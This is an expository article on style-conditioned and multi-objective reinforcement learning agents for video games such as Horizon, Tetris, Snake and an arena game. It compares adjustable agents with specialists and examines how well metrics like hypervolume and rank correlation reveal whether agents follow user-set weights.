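*Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) also adds style rewards to a task reward, but it learns them from examples of play, since some behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to define. For each style, a second network estimates whether an action came from the agent or from the example player, and the agent earns more reward when its actions resemble the player's. Adjustable inputs set how much each style counts. With suitable examples, this method could distinguish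 careful shooting from explosions, but someone would first have to record play in every style.

### Switching and combining styles

The agent copes well with a change of style mid-battle, although it never trained on one. The team tested every switch between the six weapon styles, requesting the new style when the enemy was down to half its health. Aloy selected the new weapon after an average of 3.5 steps, or 0.7 seconds, and the agent still won nearly all its battles. Switching to traps might take longer, since Aloy has to lay them and lure the enemy in.

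Capobianco and colleagues also requested two styles at once, which the agent had almost certainly never practised. They tried all 16 valid pairings of a weapon or traps with an element. The requested weapon or traps did the most damage in 15 pairings and came second in the other. The requested element came first in 12 and second in the other four.

The weights probably explain the one failure with a weapon. When asked to use the Skykiller and fire, Aloy did slightly more damage with a bow (1,100 points) than with the Skykiller (1,049). A point of Skykiller damage earns at most 0.3, while a point of damage to a burning enemy earns up to 4.5, so the two preferences can count unequally even when both are set to the maximum. The agent therefore had a strong incentive to keep the enemy burning and little incentive to do it with the Skykiller.

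The agent also won 88% to 95% of its battles against three unfamiliar machines, although two of them could fly and none of its training enemies did. It struggled against two strong enemies at once, and its win rate against Thunderjaws fell from 75% for one to 23% for a pair. Its style score fell only from 0.77 to 0.69, so it mostly kept to the requested style even while losing.

### Older agents with adjustable traits

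Seven years earlier, Källström and Heintz, in *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2019), proposed adjustable agents for simulations that train people. An instructor could make an opponent more or less competitive to suit a student's skill. Their network received the weights along with an image of the scene, and the program combined the rewards at every step, much as Sony's does.

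The experiments used grids of 8 by 8 squares. In one, an agent had to collect two items on opposite sides of a road with moving cars. The adjustable weights covered time, walking on the road and collisions. At the safest setting, the agent took a longer route, averaging 28.6 steps, and almost never collided. At the fastest, it averaged 14.2 steps and 2.1 collisions per episode. In a second grid, where the agent competed with another for red items, changing the weights reduced the number it took from 1.43 to 0.06 per episode.

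Game studios also use agents with different styles to learn how a new level will play for cautious and reckless players. One way is to train a separate agent for each type of player. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) reports that halving a penalty in the reward turned defensive agents into balanced ones. *Stack more levels* (2026) still trains separate agents to play Mario. They share a base reward for getting through the level, and only those meant to kill enemies or collect coins receive a bonus.

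At the game company Ubisoft, Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble replaced the separate agents with a single one, CARI, in *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input* (2022, first presented in 2021). CARI controls three heroes in a turn-based shooting game. At the start of every training game, the program gives the network seven random reward coefficients for events such as stabbing an enemy, keeping the team close together or winning. In 20,000 test games with random coefficients, the agent's behaviour changed smoothly with the settings, even somewhat beyond the range used in training. Designers could therefore also get intermediate styles, which are probably closer to how most people play.

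CARI did not show which coefficients would reproduce a given person's style, a weakness that *UBCL* (2025) also criticises. The CARI team's follow-up, *Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation* (2022), therefore replaced the coefficients with targets. A designer can set the new agent, CARMI, to shoot as often as the 2.5% of players who shoot least, without guessing which reward would produce this. The targets came from 25 people who had played the game's levels.

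On the seven training levels, CARMI's mix of styles was closer to the players' than CARI's was. On two new levels, the two agents were about equally far from the players' mix. CARMI's win rate correctly indicated that the new levels were easier, rising from 68% to 74% while people's rose from 88% to 95%. But CARMI was clearly a weaker player than the people it was meant to stand in for.

### One adjustable agent or several specialists

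Capobianco and colleagues chose five styles on which the Horizon agent had been relatively weak and trained a specialist for each.

| Style | Style score, adjustable | Style score, specialist | Win rate, adjustable | Win rate, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Icestorm Boltblaster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Shock | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
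| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

For the first three styles, the specialists' win rate was 3 percentage points higher, a small difference given that the adjustable agent needs one network instead of many. For canisters, the adjustable agent was better on both measures. For shock, the specialist followed the style more closely but lost far more battles, so the better agent depends on whether the player cares more about style or winning.

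The older studies also found mixed results. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues compared CARI with seven specialists, training each agent for 15 hours, and CARI won more often in five of the seven styles. Its largest gain was in the style that keeps the heroes close together, where it won 72% of games, compared with 44% for the specialist. The specialist earned a reward every turn for keeping the heroes close, and it often let the game run to its ten-turn limit instead of winning. CARI may have avoided this because it had trained with many different rewards for winning. But it kept the heroes farther apart, at an average distance of 4.8 squares compared with the specialist's 3.0, so some of its extra wins came from following the style less strictly.

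In the road-crossing grid, a specialist trained for speed got stuck on a poor policy and often took the long way round. It averaged 28.7 steps, twice as many as the adjustable agent. However, the specialist trained for slow and safe travel was faster and safer than the adjustable agent.

Practising other styles can evidently help an agent that is stuck on a poor strategy. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that it also helps the network learn a better representation of the game, or leads the agent to explore more. Experiments by Nauman and colleagues support the idea that varied rewards can help in themselves. Their agent collected experience for a single goal, but learning from that experience re-scored with other rewards improved its performance on the goal by around 10% across 23 tasks. The benefit disappeared with a much smaller network, which may partly explain why Marvi and colleagues'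 small adjustable driver did worse than one with a fixed reward.

### Does a permanent task make a difference?

Capobianco and colleagues say that their approach differs from multi-objective learning because it always emphasises one main task and usually has only one or two styles active. As a description of the mathematics, this is unconvincing. With one active style, the agent maximises the task reward plus θ times the style reward. Dividing the total by 1 + θ doesn't change which policy is best, and it gives ordinary weights:

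$$\frac{1}{1+\theta}\ \text{on the task},\qquad \frac{\theta}{1+\theta}\ \text{on the style}.$$

At θ = 3, for example, the task has a weight of 0.25 and the style 0.75. A negative θ amounts to a positive weight on avoiding the style. Keeping the task fixed therefore excludes only settings in which the task has no weight.

Multi-objective researchers have also fixed part of the reward and varied the rest. In the road-crossing grid, Källström and Heintz fixed the reward for collecting an item at 50 and varied only the other weights. Surmann and colleagues' car has a core reward that the passenger can't change. Both lines of work also re-score old experience. In multi-objective research, Abels and colleagues do this, and *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019) replays past experience under randomly chosen preferences.

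The adjustable distances in Gran Turismo are more likely to be a real difference. Each distance determines when a car counts as too close, so changing it changes the reward function itself, which no weighted sum of a fixed list of rewards can do. But the simulated traffic described earlier also uses random thresholds of this kind, and they are unrelated to having a permanent task.

The fixed task is still useful because it gives the player a sensible default, with every style at zero, and the agent wastes no training on requests that ignore the enemy. In CARI, by contrast, the coefficient for winning could be zero, so some training games gave no direct reward for victory.

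Always including a task reward also doesn't guarantee that the agent puts the task first. At high melee weights, the agent accepted many more defeats in order to use the spear, and against Burrowers it sometimes gave up a certain victory. A player who wants to win nine battles in ten, and otherwise use the spear as much as possible, has a threshold like the diver's in Deep Sea Treasure. The fixed task reward doesn't enforce that threshold. The player has to find the highest melee weight that still meets it, and that weight will be lower against a Slaughterspine than against a Burrower.

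## Tetris, Snake and an arena game: testing whether agents follow the weights

Capobianco and colleagues checked whether Aloy followed a request for the spear by measuring how much of the damage came from the spear. Many studies of multi-objective agents have no such direct check and rely on general scores for a set of results. An agent can do well on some of these scores even if the user's weights have no effect on its behavior.

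### Four common scores

Two policies from the commuting example show how the scores work. The metro scores 9 on time and 2 on comfort, and the river boat scores 2 on time and 9 on comfort. Ana's weights for time and comfort are (0.8, 0.2), and Ben's are (0.3, 0.7).

Hypervolume, which Shah and Jeewa used on Deep Sea Treasure, is the size of the region that a set of results dominates, measured from a reference point **r**:

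$$\text{HV} = \text{Vol}\Big(\bigcup_{\mathbf{v}} [\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{v}]\Big).$$

With **r** at (0, 0), the metro covers a rectangle of 9 × 2 = 18 and the boat another of 18. They overlap in a square of 4, so the hypervolume is 32. *LEMUR* (2026) attributes the popularity of hypervolume to its being the only common score that is always higher for a set that dominates another. When neither set dominates, the choice of reference point can decide which scores higher. The tram alone, at (7, 6), covers 42, more than the metro and boat together. If **r** moves to (−10, −10), the metro and boat together cover 312 and the tram covers 272.

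Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring results. When the *n* results are sorted on each objective, sparsity is the sum of the squared gaps across all objectives, divided by *n* − 1. A low value is supposed to be good because it means users have finely spaced options. The metro and the boat have a sparsity of 7² + 7² = 98. The metro and a near copy of it, at (8.9, 2.1), have a sparsity of only 0.02 but offer almost no choice. *LEMUR* warns about such collapsed sets and advises reading sparsity together with hypervolume. Sparsity also tends to change along with hypervolume, so *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1.

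Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, argued that researchers should judge a set by what it is worth to users. In its usual form for linear weights, expected utility takes the best result in the set for each user and averages over users:

$$\text{EU} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[\max_{\mathbf{v}}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}\right].$$

Ana's best result is the metro, worth 7.6 to her, and Ben's is the boat, worth 6.9, so the expected utility is 7.25.

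Cosine similarity compares the direction of a user's weights with the direction of the result the user gets. It is 1 when the two are in the same proportions, and it falls as the angle between them widens. The alignment angle that Surmann and colleagues use for their car is closely related.

### An agent that does the opposite

Suppose one agent gives Ana the metro and Ben the boat, and a second agent gives Ana the boat and Ben the metro. A third gives everybody the tram.

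| Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility, best result for each user | Expected utility, result each user gets | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights | 32 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 0.99 |
| Does the opposite | 32 | 7.25 | 3.75 | 0.52 |
| Always the tram | 42 | 6.55 | 6.55 | 0.90 |

The second agent gets a perfect score on expected utility because the formula uses Ana's favourite from the whole set, the metro, even though the agent gave the metro to Ben. Hypervolume and sparsity don't reveal the swap either, because neither uses the weights.

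Scoring the result each user actually gets solves this problem. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Huang and colleagues define expected utility this way. *C-MORL* (2024) uses the agent's actual results for weight-conditioned policies, but the best available result for sets of separate policies. The expected-utility function in *Performance indicators*, part of the MORL-Baselines software toolkit, takes only a front and a list of weights, so it doesn't receive any information about which weights produced which result.

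Picking the best result afterwards is reasonable if the user can try every setting and compare, as the truck's operator could.

Even the corrected version measures how well the agent serves users, not whether it responds to their weights. An agent that gives Ana (7, 1) and Ben (1, 7) follows the weights perfectly, but its expected utility is only 5.5, so the two users together are better off with the agent that always takes the tram.

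Cosine similarity does detect the swap, but it doesn't show the direction of an error. For a user with equal weights, the metro and the boat are both 32.5 degrees off. An agent that ignored the weights and always returned equal amounts of three objectives would also get a high score, averaging about 0.84 over evenly spread weights.

### Correlating a weight with its own return

De las Heras Molins and colleagues define controllability as the degree to which a change in the weights produces the desired change in behaviour. For each objective *d* they write

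$$\text{CO}^d = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[f^d(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}})\right],$$

where **v** with the subscript **w** is the agent's return under those weights and *f* measures how well the two fit together. For *f* they propose a rank correlation, usually Spearman's. The program ranks the tested weights on one objective from lowest to highest, ranks the agent's returns on that objective in the same way, and correlates the two lists of ranks. The result is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and around 0 if there is no relation.

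For example, suppose weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 lead to returns of 2, 3, 5, 4 and 9. Only the third and fourth returns are out of order, and Spearman's correlation is 0.9. It would still be 0.9 if the last return were 900. The researchers prefer this measure when returns should be somewhat proportional to weights, but it uses only ranks, so it can't test for proportionality.

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had already used a similar "ordering score" for agents that allocate a simulated city's resources. It averages the score over all objectives, whereas de las Heras Molins and colleagues report it separately for each objective. Earlier work, including *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), measured controllability by cosine similarity.

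### Three games and two agents that ignore the weights

De las Heras Molins and colleagues then tested whether the common scores could pick out the one agent that responds to weights. Their three games each have three objectives:

- In Tetris, the agent earns rewards for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them.
- In Snake, up to 256 snakes share a grid. Each earns 0.1 for eating food and 0.01 for eating the remains of another snake, and loses 1 for a fatal collision.
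- In the arena game, a simplified version of games like Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Agents earn rewards for gaining experience and destroying towers, and lose 1 for dying.

The responsive agent uses a weight-conditioned version of multi-objective PPO (MOPPO), the kind of algorithm that trained the truck. The second agent also learns with random weights, but its network never receives them, so it can learn only one compromise for all users. The third uses ordinary PPO with a single reward. The team trained each agent 30 times on each game and selected the best runs by game performance and by return under equal weights. It then tested the responsive agent with 30 evenly spaced weight vectors and ran the other two for the same number of batches.

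| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cosine similarity | Sparsity (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | PPO | 1.33 | 2.31 | 0.79 | 0.4 |
| Arena | MOPPO, weights hidden | 0.34 | 1.65 | 0.76 | 0.6 |
| Arena | MOPPO, weights given | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 7.2 |
| Snake | PPO | 1.17 | 1.99 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Snake | MOPPO, weights hidden | 0.31 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 0.4 |
| Snake | MOPPO, weights given | 1.02 | 1.97 | 0.78 | 8.8 |
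| Tetris | PPO | 0.13 | 5.68 | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| Tetris | MOPPO, weights hidden | 0.12 | 5.71 | 0.65 | 0.0 |
| Tetris | MOPPO, weights given | 0.43 | 5.82 | 0.72 | 23.4 |

The responsive agent ranks first on hypervolume and expected utility only in Tetris. Its cosine similarity is the highest by a small margin in Tetris and the arena game, and ties with PPO's in Snake. It has the worst sparsity score in every game, because sparsity rewards small gaps between results, and an agent that repeats itself leaves only tiny ones.

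The rank correlations for the responsive agent vary a great deal between objectives:

| Game | Objective | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing lines | 0.87 |
| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.70 |
| Arena | Gaining experience | 0.74 |
| Arena | Staying alive | 0.52 |
| Arena | Destroying towers | 0.06 |
| Snake | Staying alive | 0.96 |
| Snake | Eating food | −0.16 |
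| Snake | Eating remains | −0.66 |

With 30 pairs, chance alone gives a correlation between about −0.36 and 0.36 in 95% of cases, so the figures for towers and food are consistent with no effect. Averaging over objectives can also mislead. The three Snake correlations average 0.05, although the agent follows one weight almost perfectly and does nearly the opposite on another.

These figures all come from selected runs, and the study doesn't report how much the correlations vary between training runs. Another 30 runs could produce an agent that responds to the tower weight, or one that responds less well in Tetris.

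### Responsive or useful

PPO's high hypervolume in the arena game is correct. The researchers rescaled each objective so that the worst result from any of the three agents became 0 and the best became 1, then set the reference point 0.1 below 0 on each objective. The highest possible hypervolume is therefore about 1.1³, or 1.331. PPO scored 1.3302, so at least one of its results must be within 0.1 of the maximum on all three objectives at once. Whatever weights they chose, most users would probably be better off with PPO, even though it doesn't use those weights.

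De las Heras Molins and colleagues conclude that conditioning a policy on weights trades some peak performance for more varied behaviour. Results from their control agent, MOPPO with hidden weights, suggest another explanation for much of the loss. It had only one behaviour to learn, yet it did slightly worse than the responsive version in the arena and much worse in Snake. The random training weights, or the need to estimate three values instead of one, may therefore do more harm than giving the agent the weights as input. Tuning may also matter, because the team tuned MOPPO only in Tetris, the one game where the responsive agent came out ahead. In the arena, only the multi-objective version had a penalty for dying, so PPO apparently trained on a different reward.

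The benefit of a responsive agent is clearest when a user's wishes change during a game. In one Tetris game of 1,000 steps, or about a minute, the researchers began with weights of 0.5 each on dropping pieces and clearing lines and zero on rotation. At step 500 they put all the weight on rotation. The agent soon rotated pieces much more often, without retraining. The rewards shifted after a short delay, which the researchers attribute to the network's memory of recent steps. Because this was a single game with an extreme change of weights, it shows that the agent can switch objectives but not how precisely it follows the weights.

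### When a perfect agent gets a low correlation

The measure assumes that the return on an objective should rise steadily with its weight. For two objectives, Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben (2023), in *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives*, include a theorem that the best solution to a weighted sum does move in one direction as the weight changes. The same argument works for more objectives if the other weights keep their proportions. Let λ be the weight on one objective divided by the total weight on the rest. Suppose the best policy at λ returns *v* on that objective and a weighted average of *m* on the others, and the best policy at a higher λ′ returns *v*′ and *m*′. Each policy is best at its own weights, so

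$$\lambda v + m \ge \lambda v' + m' \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda' v' + m' \ge \lambda' v + m.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)(*v*′ − *v*) ≥ 0, so the return can't fall when the weight rises.

The 30 weight vectors in the game tests don't keep the proportions among the other weights fixed, though. Suppose one policy returns (5, 10, 0) and another returns (3, 0, 10). A user with weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) should choose the first, and a user with weights (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) should choose the second. The second user cares more about the first objective but gets less of it, because the policy that returns more of it otherwise returns only the second objective, which this user hardly values. A perfect agent would therefore score lower on the test when returns on different objectives rise and fall together.

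If the weights cover all combinations evenly, such cases can lower a perfect agent's correlation but can't make it negative. The size of one weight is then unrelated to the proportions among the others, so differences between sets of proportions cancel out. Within each set, the return still rises or stays level as that weight grows. So in a game with one player and a fixed environment, a strongly negative correlation would mean that the agent is failing to maximise its own weighted reward.

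A perfect agent also scores lower when only a few policies are ever best. De Weck and Willcox teach in a course at MIT that evenly spread weights don't always produce evenly spread solutions, and Deep Sea Treasure is an extreme case. With eleven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 on treasure, the nearest treasure is best at the two lowest weights and the farthest is best at the other nine. An agent that always picks correctly gets a correlation of 0.67. A little random noise in the returns would put the tied results in random order and lower the average correlation to 0.45.

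It would help to report how many useful policies the game offers, because a correlation of 0.6 would be much more worrying in a game with many than in one with only two. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* defines an "effective coverage" that counts the policies in a set, giving less weight to those that are best for few users. It is about 3 for the commuting example, where the metro, tram and boat each suit roughly a third of the possible weights, and about 1.5 for Deep Sea Treasure. Like the usual version of expected utility, it is calculated by picking the best result for each user afterwards, so it can't replace the correlation.

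### The order of the returns and their size

A high correlation can also be misleading, since a weight that barely changes the return still gets a perfect score if the order is right. Huang and colleagues therefore calculated both the slope of the return and the share of pairs in the right order for their walking robots, varying one weight from 0.05 to 0.95 while keeping the others in proportion. With late merging, the weight on foot clearance had a smaller effect than with early merging (a slope of 0.58 against 0.79) but put more pairs in the right order (98% against 88%). The weight on smoothness had almost no effect with late merging. Its slope was 0.009, and 53% of pairs were in the right order, when chance would give 50%.

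Because the tested weights are evenly spaced, the slope formula reduces to the difference between the last and first returns divided by 0.9, so the returns in between don't affect it. To tell whether an agent follows a weight, a user needs to see both numbers, or preferably the whole curve.

Huang and colleagues also used hypervolume to check whether their robots responded to the weights, but it can't show that. They reasoned that a robot whose gait never changed would score about 0.5 on each of the five styles, for a hypervolume of 0.5⁵, or 0.03, while their robots reached 0.10 to 0.32. But an unchanging gait that scored 0.8 on every style would reach 0.33.

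Jiang and colleagues' results show that a network can have high coverage and still follow the weights poorly. On one of their largest problems, with 100 kinds of demand to supply, a network designed for graphs had over four times the hypervolume of a plain network (33.7 million against 7.9 million), but its ordering score was only 0.54, compared with 0.82 for the plain network. They rescale correlations to run from 0 to 1, so 0.54 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.08. On two of their harder problems, the ordering score also changed with the way the program sampled the weights.

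### Finding the cause

A correlation near zero can come from the agent, the rewards, the game or the measurement, and several explanations are plausible for the towers in the arena game. Destroying a tower earns 4.53, so it outweighs a death once its weight is more than about a fifth of the weight on staying alive. The agent may therefore already be attacking towers as much as it can over most of the range of weights. Towers may also fall when a team is winning anyway, and PPO's results suggest that good play brings high returns on all three objectives.

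Discounting may also hide the effect. The researchers calculated returns with a discount factor of 0.995 per step, while a game can last 5,000 steps. A tower that falls after 1,000 steps adds only 0.03 to the return, so an agent could destroy many more towers late in the game and the correlation would barely change. Counting the destroyed towers would be a simple way to check this.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that the negative correlation in Snake instead comes from the reward design. Even with a weight of 0.9 on eating remains and 0.05 on each of the other objectives, the penalty for a fatal collision equals the reward for five or six bites of remains. A snake with all its weight on remains receives only 0.01 per bite, so its training signal may be too weak to compete with signals from users who care about survival. This snake also has no direct reason to avoid collisions,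 and dying early limits how much it can eat.

Snake also has many players, and the argument about perfect agents doesn't cover multiplayer games. All the snakes in a test batch follow the same weights, so changing the weights also changes the competition and the supply of remains. The average return on remains could go down even if each snake is responding sensibly to the others.

Two further experiments would help identify the cause. One is to train a specialist with all its weight on remains and put it among snakes whose behaviour stays fixed. If it eats more remains than the adjustable agent does there, the adjustable agent has failed to learn something the game allows. The other is to make the three rewards similar in size and retrain the adjustable agent. If the correlation then becomes positive, the original reward sizes were probably the cause.
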